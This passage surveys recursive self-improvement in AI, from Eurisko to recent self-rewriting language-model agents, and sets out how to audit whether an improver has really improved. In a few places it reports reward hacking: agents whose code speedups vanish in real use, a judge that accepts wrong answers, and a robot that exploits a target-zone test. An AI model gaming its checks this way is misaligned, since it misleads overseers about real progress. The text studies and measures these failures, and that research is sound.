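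So a large part of Eurisko's creativity depended on a language that people had spent years adapting to its methods. The program could extend this language a little. While designing computer chips, it replaced an overcrowded slot for a device's parts with separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part. On average, it created one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found. A well-chosen slot can bring new ideas within reach, as the eleventh operation did in the earlier search.

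But Eurisko could not readily replace its whole system of units and slots with another way of representing ideas. In Boden's terms, it mostly explored a conceptual space and sometimes made small changes to it, while Lenat made the larger transformations. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown call finding a suitable representation as serious a bottleneck as building better tools for people to enter knowledge. They next wanted Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary as it entered new fields.

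### Why the improvement ran down

Kenneth Haase of MIT studied the problem by rebuilding the program. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) describes his version, Cyrano. Haase accepts Lenat and Brown's explanation but considers it incomplete, because a program needs both a good starting language and a way to produce new concepts in a form it can use to make further discoveries.

His main example is AM's step from sets to numbers. To find a standard way to write all lists of the same size, one of AM's rules replaced every item with the letter T. A list of three ships and a list of three stars both became T, T, T, which could serve as the number three. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them, and addition and multiplication soon followed.

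Haase's follow-up, *Discovery Systems* (1987), explains why AM used this rule only once. The rule recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing their items. It could not find similar patterns in the new concepts it had made possible. On Yudkowsky's ladder, the rule took AM to a higher rung but could not take it any further.

There is less evidence of a decline in Eurisko itself. Lenat's 1983 paper reports growing success and nothing comparable to AM's falling share of good concepts. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful types of slot. Those 18 lasting additions to its methods average about one every 28 hours. Lenat does not say when each one appeared, so we can't tell whether the pace was rising or falling. He reports that the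 program found no powerful heuristics specific to the branches of mathematics it studied.

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought highly of Eurisko. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes him calling it perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he treated it as a case of self-improvement that stalled. He argued that its changes did not lead to enough further changes because it made them blindly or by following simple rules, without the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search.

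Hanson found Lenat's own explanation more plausible. Lenat had concluded that programs like Eurisko learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and he later started Cyc, a project to enter an enormous amount of everyday knowledge by hand. On this view, such programs need more knowledge rather than a better design.

The failed edits to the control code fit both accounts, since Lenat blamed them on the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. That poor grasp could mean that it knew too few facts or that it could not understand the ones it had. The tournament wins count slightly against Hanson's account, because Lenat thought ignorance of real warfare had helped. But a game with fixed rules and a fast simulator needs much less outside knowledge than most research. The biggest documented gain came from reorganising the heuristics into smaller slots, which neither account singles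 out.

### Attempts to reproduce it

Lenat did not release Eurisko's source code, and according to the 2009 post, nobody had confirmed his results. The post raised the possibility that the program was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people. The comparison is partly fair because Lenat's daily choices influenced the results, but it can't explain everything, since the fleets had to win under rules he did not control. The tournaments did not test whether a simpler program with the same battle simulator might also have found a winning fleet.

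The post's author also knew of no serious attempt to reproduce the work, although Haase had made such an attempt more than 20 years earlier. He built the first version of Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions, then redesigned it. By 1987, Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how a program should choose among possible new concepts, so it neither confirmed nor refuted Lenat's main claims.

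AM had raised similar doubts. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a success because it did something new, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase praised Lenat for returning to AM's failures when most researchers would have moved on. Lenat learned a good deal from them, but he could not separate the effects of the heuristics, the language and his own choices by building a new program.

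The source code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame searched a public archive of old Stanford files for filenames from Lenat's thesis and found both programs, along with files related to Traveller. Lenat's section of the archive had been password-protected during his lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko running on a modern version of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes", according to White_Flame.

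This shows that a working program existed, and it lets others examine details that Lenat's papers left out. It does not yet confirm his results, because the instructions seveno4 published explain how to load and start Eurisko but report no new heuristics or tournament fleet. To measure the program's own contribution, someone would have to run it repeatedly without Lenat's daily corrections, both with and without the heuristics it had written.

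## How to test whether the improver has improved

Testing whether an improver has improved means comparing it with an earlier version of itself, which Lenat did not report doing with Eurisko. Few people who build self-improving systems from language models make this comparison, although it is much easier for them because they can save and rerun every version. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and explained why a rising score is not a substitute for the comparison.

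Most of these systems work in a loop. An improver proposes a change, such as a new instruction or tool, and a judge scores the changed system. The judge may be a set of tests or another model. If the changed system scores higher than the current version, the loop keeps the change. Chen and colleagues call the scores used in these decisions the "development signal", and call an evaluation that isn't used in them an "audit".

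### Five different claims

Researchers who run such a loop might claim any of five things about it, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A better product | The final system beats the initial one | An audit on tasks that the loop never used for any choice |
| Accumulating gains | The system keeps getting better from round to round | An audit of the version kept at each round |
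| Repeatable gains | The loop produces gains again if it restarts from the beginning | Audits of two or more complete runs |
| A better improver | A later improver gets more out of the same system than an earlier one | A swap test, which gives both improvers the same start and the same budget |
| Growing improver gains | The improver's advantage increases over time | A series of swap tests |

Evidence about the product doesn't settle whether the improver has improved. The first three claims can all be true of a loop whose improver never changes, and an improver can get better while the system's scores level off because little remains to improve.

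### Gains that come from luck

Even a claim that the product has improved can be wrong, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a loop scores its initial system and then tries 99 changes, none of which makes a real difference. It keeps each change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the initial score, since only luck separates the two. The second has a one-in-three chance of being the best of three, and the last has a one-in-100 chance of being the best of 100. These chances add up to 4.2, so the loop accepts about four useless changes on average. With 1,000 useless changes, it would accept about 6.5.

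If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of two points, the loop would report a gain of about five points even though nothing had improved. A graph of the accepted versions would show the score rising at every step, but an unbiased audit would find no gain on average.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. In a real loop, every version is usually tested on the same tasks, so the errors are partly correlated. If luck affected every version identically, the loop would accept none of the useless changes. Therefore, 4.2 is a reference point, not an estimate for any particular system.

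The noise can be large. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) reports that an unchanged programming agent's success rate on 40 tasks shifted by 7.5, 5 and 12.5 points in three series of repeated tests. *Third Eye* (2026) measures how much a reported score is inflated when researchers also use it to choose the best candidate. With one candidate there was no inflation, but with three the reported score was 2.09 points too high.

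The simplest remedy is to score the final system on tasks that nobody used to choose changes, settings or the version to report. Researchers can also run the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with changes that can't help, and see how much it seems to gain. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) does this with Minecraft agents, giving them relevant experience, unrelated experience, shuffled experience or none. Relevant experience seemed to help slightly in one test, but with only five runs of each kind, every confidence interval included zero.

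Another remedy is to make the loop less likely to accept useless changes. If a rule accepts 5% of useless changes, a run that tests 1,000 of them would accept about 50. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) therefore proposes a rule that limits false acceptances over the whole run, not just in each comparison.

### A judge and an auditor with the same bias

New tasks don't help if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose the judge is a language model that gives long answers higher scores. The loop will tend to keep changes that make answers longer, and if the same model does the audit, it will give the longer answers higher scores on the new tasks too.

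Chen and colleagues use a number, λ, to measure how strongly the auditor shares the judge's bias. It is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. The audit overstates the real gain by λ times the increase in bias. If increased bias adds ten points to the judge's score for the system, and λ is 0.5, the audit will overstate the real gain by five points.

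Using a model from another company as the judge may not solve the problem. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, the share of a model's answers that its own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

Researchers need a reference with unrelated errors to find out how much bias the auditor shares. This could be tests that run the code, a fixed set of correct answers, or experts whose agreement they have measured. Such references are much easier to find in programming and mathematics than in work whose quality is a matter of opinion. Even an automatic test can have a loophole. In one robotics study, the robot learned to stop exactly on the edge of the target zone and never completed its task.

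*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) ranks judges by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a system's assessment of itself at the bottom. In its survey of 1,250 papers, the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement tend to have judges near the top of this ranking. Better judging may be the reason, but programming and mathematics might also be easier to improve at.

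If a loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. If marking becomes more generous, scores will rise even if the system stays the same. The remedy is to check each new judge against a fixed outside standard.

### When the system and the improver change together

Even if researchers have ruled out luck and bias and the gains really are getting larger, the improver may be no better than before. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later improver seems eight times as good, although the whole difference comes from the starting system.

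This could happen if A is a program that lacks most of the parts it needs, while B has all of them and fails because of one small bug. Both score zero, so choosing starting systems with equal scores doesn't make the comparison fair. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an improver might get better while its gains shrink as the system approaches the highest possible score.

In an ordinary run, each improver works only on versions of the system from its own stage of the run. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, no number of such runs can show whether the improver matters. A theory in which every improver is equally good would fit the data just as well as one in which they differ. Real loops may not meet this condition exactly, since chance can produce different improvers for the same system, but a loop that changes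 its improver only through its own edits comes close.

A version that scores well now may be a poor starting point for further training, so *Third Eye* recommends measuring the gain from an update and then the gain after the next one. These measurements show more about how the system develops than its current score does, but they still don't separate the improver's effect from that of the system it works on.

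### The swap test

To separate them, researchers have to pair improvers and systems in a way the loop did not. In a swap test, they give an earlier improver and a later one identical copies of a starting system and the same budget. They then audit the resulting systems, using enough runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. In the example above, both improvers would add 0.1 to system A, and the later one's apparent advantage would disappear.

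Researchers must first decide what counts as part of the improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends restoring whatever holds the improver's knowledge. If that knowledge is in the model's weights, the earlier improver needs the earlier weights. If it is in a memory, instructions or code, the earlier improver needs the earlier versions of those, while the tools and everything else stay the same.

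*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes two ways to compare a robot's improver with its predecessor. If both improvers learn from the same recordings, the test measures how well each uses experience. If each chooses what the robot practises, the test also measures how well each collects experience. An improver that chooses useful exercises might look no better than its predecessor when both learn from the same recordings.

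The result may depend on the starting system, because a later improver might have adapted to later versions of its own system and do badly with an early one. It is better to choose several starting systems in advance and report the average result. The underlying model can matter too. In *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (2026), experience from earlier rounds helped a larger model make further improvements but did not help a smaller one.

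Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, letting the improver change in one run and freezing it in the other. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports that freezing the improver lowered the final score by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another. This comparison helps people decide whether to let the improver change.

But after the first few rounds, the two improvers are working on different systems. A reliable difference between the runs suggests that changing the improver helped at some point, but not that the final improver is better than the original. For example, a change in the second round might have led to a design that was easy to improve, and the original improver might have done just as well starting from that design.

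Swap tests are expensive because every run is a complete improvement process. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which calls the same method an "ignition test", used three runs per improver. That was too few for a firm conclusion, and the paper describes the cost of stronger evidence as prohibitive.

A series of swap tests could show that the improver's advantage is growing, but not that feedback will run away. In the basic growth model with an r of 0.7, a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same start by a margin that grew with each generation, because it could do more research on the same computers. But progress would slow down as further improvements became harder to find. Swap tests don't measure this growing difficulty because they always return to the same starting point. To predict a runaway, researchers would also need to know how quickly the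 difficulty rises.

### How many studies make the comparison

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers whose title or abstract contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. By 17 October 2026 there were 173. They excluded surveys, theoretical papers and others without an improvement loop that someone had run and evaluated, which left 114. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

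Of the 90 studies, 81 report some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided development, but only 54 clearly use tasks that played no part in any choice. Only 20 audit two or more complete runs of the loop. The evidence is weakest on whether the improver itself got better. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with matched budgets.

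| Comparison reported | Studies claiming a better improver |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, identical starts, matched budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, identical starts, budgets not clearly matched | 3 |
| Evolving and frozen improvers | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the judge | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The new method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, and the other result was mixed. Three of the four matched swap tests favoured the later improver. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tests are few and researchers may be more likely to publish successes.

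Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for the first reading. It answered 30 questions about each paper and pointed to a passage for each answer. A person then independently answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 papers. The person and the AI disagreed on 177 of 900 answers, and a third reader, who did not know which answers came from the AI, sided with the person 174 times. By that standard, about 19% of the AI's answers in the sample were wrong.

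The researchers clarified their rules and had the AI assistant revise its answers for all the papers, but no person checked most of the answers outside the sample. The count of 54 studies with fully separate evaluation, or 60% of the 90, may therefore be too high. Among the sampled papers that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, the share with fully separate evaluation was 45% after checking.

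The count of four is more reliable because another coder checked the comparisons without seeing the earlier answers. Chen and colleagues then removed two apparent swap tests in which the starting systems were not identical. The count still depends on how strict the rules are, and would rise to seven if the budgets did not have to match. The coder looked only at papers that the earlier reading had flagged for an improver claim or comparison, so the check could have missed other qualifying studies.

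The search leaves out similar work under other names and anything companies have not published. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 well-known works selected by another survey, most of them from outside the search and also not a random sample. Eight claimed a better improver, and only one had made the strict comparison. The field is also changing quickly, since 106 of the 173 papers had appeared since the start of September. The census counts what papers report, so a missing swap test does not mean the improver failed to improve.

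### Whether a better improver is only faster

Even a well-run swap test doesn't distinguish speed from creativity. Suppose each improver has a day to work. If the later one tries the same kinds of change ten times as fast, it may produce a better system by the end of the day and pass the test, even though the earlier improver might have found the same changes in ten days.

A test can instead limit both improvers to the same number of proposals, such as 100, so that working faster gives no advantage. But the later improver might still take more time or use much more computing power on each proposal, so Chen and colleagues recommend that studies say exactly which resource they matched. They did not record whether improvers had become faster or more creative.

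To separate the two, a tester would have to run both improvers across a wide range of budgets. In this invented example, each score measures how much an improver adds to the same starting system.

| Improver | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Later, ten times as fast | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Later, more creative | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

In a one-day swap test, the faster later improver and the more creative one each gain four points, while the earlier improver gains two, so the test can't distinguish the two later improvers. Giving the earlier improver ten days doesn't distinguish them either, because it then matches what each of them did in one day. The difference appears only in longer runs. The earlier improver eventually matches everything the faster one can do, but even after 1,000 days it has not reached what the more creative one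 achieves in ten days.

Researchers are unlikely to give a large AI system a thousand times its normal budget for such a test, but they could run it on small problems, where a full run takes minutes. The result might not carry over to larger problems. They could also save every proposal, including the rejected ones, and check whether the earlier improver proposed the later one's successful changes. If it proposed but rejected them, the later improver has become better at choosing. If it never proposed anything like them, even with much more time, the later improver has probably become more creative.

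## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own improver

A swap test is only useful for a system that changes its improver, because otherwise researchers have nothing to compare. Since 2023, several groups have built such systems from language models, and a few have run the test. These systems derive from a much stricter earlier design, which accepts a change only after proving that it helps.

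### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. One part of its program works on tasks while another, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the program's own code. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, software, surroundings and utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. If the searcher proves that installing some new code now would bring more expected utility than carrying on as before, the machine installs the code. The new code may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

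The value of keeping the old code includes the chance of finding a better change later. Suppose a rewrite would help immediately but make the machine much slower at finding proofs. If keeping the old code would be worth more in the long run, the machine could not prove that the rewrite was better, so it would not make the change. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change with a lower expected value than keeping the old code.

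*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* notes that nobody has built a full Gödel machine because proving that a change will help is generally impractical. Such proofs are easiest when a change affects only speed. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps, because the proof concerns only the two routines. A new way of learning might help a machine diagnose diseases, but proving this would require axioms that describe the patients it will see in more detail than anyone can write. A machine that made only provable changes would therefore tend to get faster rather than more creative.

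Some helpful changes may be impossible to prove helpful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine would have to ignore a helpful change if the statement that it helps were one of them. But Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, warn against reading Gödel's theorem as a direct limit on AI systems. A system that accepts good test results in place of a proof can try any change, though it will sometimes keep useless ones.

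### STOP, an improver applied to itself

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts with a short program called the seed improver. The seed improver takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. STOP then gives the seed improver its own code to improve.

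Improving an improver requires a way to score it. STOP applies each candidate improver to a set of ordinary programming problems and averages the scores of the resulting programs. Since every candidate starts from the same programs, this is close to a swap test.

STOP can change only the improver's code, while the language model's weights and the scoring stay fixed. Zelikman and colleagues therefore said that it was not full recursive self-improvement.

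With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better on average than the seed improver, but with weaker models they did worse. This is probably because a weak model writes a poor improver, which is then used to write the next one.

Some of GPT-4's versions of the improver used beam search, which develops several promising candidates side by side, or genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good candidates. The seed improver used neither. Programmers had used both methods for decades, and GPT-4's training data almost certainly described them. STOP therefore improved the program by turning knowledge the model already had into a working procedure, rather than by producing a new idea.

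### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), published in 2025, scores its agents by how well they program. The starting agent is a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the DGM picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its test logs, proposes a change and edits its own code to produce a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, so a change that looks poor at first can still lead to a good one.

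Li and colleagues collected the published results without rerunning the experiments. The DGM produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, the starting agent solved 20% and the best later agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents could change their tools, instructions and working procedure, but not the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

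The DGM's creators also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| Improver frozen at its original version | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |
| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7% | 30% |

The system gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified when its improver could change and 19 when the improver was frozen. On the 50-task version of Polyglot, letting the improver change added ten points, or five tasks. Like other comparisons between whole runs, these don't show that the last improver was better than the first. The archive made a bigger difference, because without it the system hardly improved.

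Eurisko had failed at this kind of self-editing. Lenat reported that its changes to its control code always caused bugs. In the DGM's run on SWE-bench Verified, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with only 32.5% when the improver was frozen or the archive was removed. A loop that breaks fewer of its children wastes fewer rounds, so it improves more efficiently even if the changes it proposes are no better.

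Most of the changes it kept would be familiar to programmers who build such agents. These changes had the agents read selected lines instead of whole files, replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the file, retry when a proposed fix was empty, and summarise a conversation that had grown too long. Another change had the agent write several fixes and choose the best, which uses more computing power on each task.

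The details of how an idea was implemented mattered as much as the idea itself. Two agents tried to make editing more precise, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5% because their implementations differed. This fits Hanson's view that better minds come from getting many details right.

Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. But the best Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench Verified, barely more than the starting agent, apparently because skill at short exercises did little to prepare it for large software projects.

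### Rating an agent by its descendants

The DGM's greedy version did worse than the full system, which suggests that an agent's current score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Wenyi Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) therefore chooses which agents to develop further by the combined success of their descendants, as *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes.

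Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and its children solve 38%, 39% and 41%. Agent B solves only 30%, but its children solve 44%, 47% and 52%. A greedy system would continue from A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. B's score might be low because of one small bug, or because it has a tool for inspecting its own failures that doesn't help until the next round.

This rule is closer to the aim of recursive self-improvement than a rule based on present scores, because it rewards agents that lead to better ones. But A and B each work only on their own code, so the rule doesn't distinguish a good improver from a good starting point. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good agent.

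### Hyperagents, where the modification procedure can change

The DGM's agents cannot edit one part of their improver, a step written by people that reads the test results and produces an instruction about what the agent should change. The DGM also relies on the overlap between programming well and changing one's own code well. If its tasks were about writing poetry, getting better at them would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

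In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed both restrictions. They put a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes changes, in one program that the meta agent can edit, so the meta agent can rewrite its own procedure for making changes. The language model is frozen, and in the main experiments the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents are also fixed.

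After 80 rounds on Polyglot, the same number as the DGM, the new system's success rate on the full set had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%. The DGM had reached 30.7% from a higher starting rate. Making the whole improver editable gave no advantage at programming, the task the DGM's fixed step was designed for.

The researchers then ran 100 rounds on two other kinds of task at once. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's movements during training. They ran every version five times and reported the median score on tasks they had not used during development.

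| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent frozen at its original version | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each kind of task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates how much the system improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One of the system's progress notes implies that accepted and rejected papers were equally common in the set it was working on. If the same is true of the test papers, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. A ready-made paper reviewer from earlier work scored 0.630.

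The same caution applies to the frozen version, which was a weak baseline. Its median score of zero on paper decisions means that in most runs it never produced a working reviewer in 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the first meta agent simple, and almost any useful addition would have improved on it. The hand-adapted DGM is a stronger baseline, and the difference between it and Hyperagents was not statistically significant.

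In the robot task, the agents wrote rewards for walking forwards during development. In the final test, they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The hand-adapted DGM often produced rewards that made the robot stand tall, while Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made it jump. Jumping is a different and better kind of solution, and nobody had asked for it during development. The hand-adapted DGM occasionally found it too.

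### Whether the improver itself transferred

To test the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues moved programs from those runs to a new kind of task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better markers. The original program started at zero accuracy and gained nothing. The transferred programs also started at zero, but their best markers reached a median accuracy of 0.630. Programs transferred from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing.

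One objection is that the task agent moved along with the meta agent. It might have contained useful code, such as a way of checking its answers, that made it easier for any improver to work on. The November 2026 version of the paper tests this by moving the two parts separately.

| Meta agent | Task agent | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
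| Original | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

With the same original task agent and the same number of rounds, the later meta agent gained 0.620, while the earlier one gained nothing. This comparison amounts to a swap test and answers most of the objection. Some doubt remains about the transferred task agent, because the upper end of its interval, 0.560, shows that the original meta agent did very well with it in at least one run.

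The transferred programs had acquired a record of which changes had raised or lowered the score, and a memory of past conclusions and plans. In one entry, the system noted that a recent change had made its reviewer accept 94% of papers, and planned a correction. These are good engineering habits rather than new ideas, and they transferred because they are useful in almost any field. They are also changes to the improver in the strict sense, because they help choose the next change rather than grade mathematics.

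In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing for 200 rounds on the mathematics task. Programs that began with the transferred code reached 0.640, and programs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improver reached about the same level sooner, in 50 rounds or fewer. The transfer therefore seems to have improved the system's speed more than what it could eventually find.

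Both groups may also have been near a ceiling. A marker that people had designed for this task scored 0.670. Starting from that marker, the system raised the score to 0.700, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full set of problems. The gain was modest, but it came from a strong starting point rather than from a program that couldn't format its answers. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

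### AIDE², an agent that improves research agents

An improver does research, so a natural way to build a better one is to select for skill at research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a system, AIDE², that does this. An inner agent receives code and a goal, such as training a more accurate model, and spends a fixed number of dollars improving the code. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent, and the system keeps a rewrite if it scores higher than every earlier version on data that the inner agent never saw.

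Throughout the main run, the outer agent was a product that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Only the inner agent changed, so the improver stayed fixed, although the agent it was improving could later take over the outer role.

In eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals and the system accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs accepted two and four proposals. The evidence of progress comes from four other benchmarks that played no part in choosing the changes. The acceptance counts are not evidence, since luck alone could produce several acceptances, as in the earlier example of 99 useless changes.

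| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four. Its lead over Weco's agent is within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The lead is clear on ALE-Bench, though Weco's agent did no better there than the simple starting agent. The weather result comes from a single task, which each agent attempted three times. The final agent found nearly the same improvement to the forecasting code every time, while the starting agent and Weco's agent each found something comparable at most once. The final agent had therefore become far more reliable at finding an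 improvement that the starting agent could already find in one run out of three.

AIDE² made two main changes to the inner agent. First, the starting agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, from cautious to aggressive. It does this with a formula from 2002 that balances trying new options against using good ones, and every five steps it also takes the best solution and continues it in a different style. Second, the final agent sends the language model a short summary of its work instead of the full history. This made a typical request 7 to 50 times shorter, which allows more steps on a fixed budget. Human engineers already knew both techniques, but the combination suited the task, and the outer agent worked out the details without help.

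Some of the other changes did less than they seemed to. One was a rule against choosing a solution whose high score might be luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on completed runs, it never changed which solution was chosen. Another change fixed a scoring script that marked every test in a set as failed whenever one test failed. The fix was legitimate, but part of the rise in the development score may have come from the corrected scoring rather than the agent. The fix can't explain the gains on the other four benchmarks.

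The final agent was also less prone to exploit faults in its tests. Researchers asked each agent to speed up pieces of code in isolation, then checked whether the gains survived when the code ran inside a real training program. Across 38 cases, the gains mostly vanished or the code crashed 55% of the time for the starting agent, 39% for Weco's and 32% for the final agent. The loop had not selected for this directly, but it scored agents on data they could not see, which also penalises exploiting such faults.

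AIDE²'s swap test compared an agent from halfway through the run with Weco's agent, both in the outer role. Each worked for 50 steps on copies of the same inner agent. Their average final scores were nearly the same, at 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The new agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's, but with three runs per agent, the researchers called the result inconclusive.

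The comparison was demanding because it was against a professional product, not an early version of the same agent. But it shows that an agent can become much better at research tasks without becoming measurably better at improving agents.

### MetaRSI, which also retrains its model

The systems described so far do not change the language model's weights. The system in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) can turn records of its own attempts into training data, edit its harness, or train the model, which changes the weights. A scheduler decides which of the three to do next and can rewrite the instructions that guide each one. After a complete cycle, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions.

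That last agent never changes, so the hierarchy stops there. The system also can't alter its final tests, the rule for releasing a new version or the record of what it has spent. The same small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills every role that needs a language model, so the ideas can't have come from a stronger model.

Tan and colleagues gave every version the same budget of text, computing time and tests, and averaged five runs. The full system gained an average of 10.9 points across four benchmarks in programming, science and mathematics. A version that used the three methods in a fixed order chosen by people gained 7.3 points. The difference suggests that choosing the order from evidence and revising the instructions as the system ran increased the gain by about half.

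In their swap test, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is the clearest result of its kind in a system that started with a working improver. Hyperagents did not, because its original improver could do almost nothing on the new task. The gains still shrank from cycle to cycle, which fits the growth model with r below 1.

MetaRSI's design limits what it can invent. It learns when to use each of its three methods and how to use them better, but it can't add a fourth, because its designers fixed the scheduler's range of choices. They also fixed which five parts of the harness it may edit: the main instructions, memory, built-in tools, stored skills and connections to outside tools. Learning to use a known set of methods better still improves the improver, but it resembles the third of Yudkowsky's stages more than the fourth, because only the designers can add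 a new kind of change.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

A system that improves its harness may use thousands of attempts at tasks to do so. Someone could instead spend the same money letting the original system try each task more times. Chen and colleagues, in their audit of self-improvement studies, call this kind of baseline a ["budget-matched comparator"].

Repeated attempts are a hard baseline to beat. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time, and a reliable test shows which answers are right. If its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 76% of the time. A new harness that solved 50% of tasks using four times the computing power would therefore do worse than the original agent given four attempts, even though the rise from 30% to 50% would look like a large improvement.

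*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares four methods given the same budget. One makes independent attempts, one revises a single attempt repeatedly, one evolves a harness for all the tasks together, and one adapts the harness to each task. Automatic harness evolution did not consistently beat using the budget for more attempts.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) estimates how much of an improvement comes from overfitting to the tasks used in development, and how much from using more computing power on each task. The remainder is an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to other work. In many settings, overfitting or extra computing power explained a large share of the gain. Testing on new tasks exposes overfitting but not the use of extra computing power, because an agent that makes more attempts will do better on new tasks too.

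The DGM's method of writing several fixes and choosing the best is one such change. AIDE² gives every inner agent the same dollar budget per task, so its gains can't come from spending more on each task. However, those gains don't account for the cost of the eight-day search.

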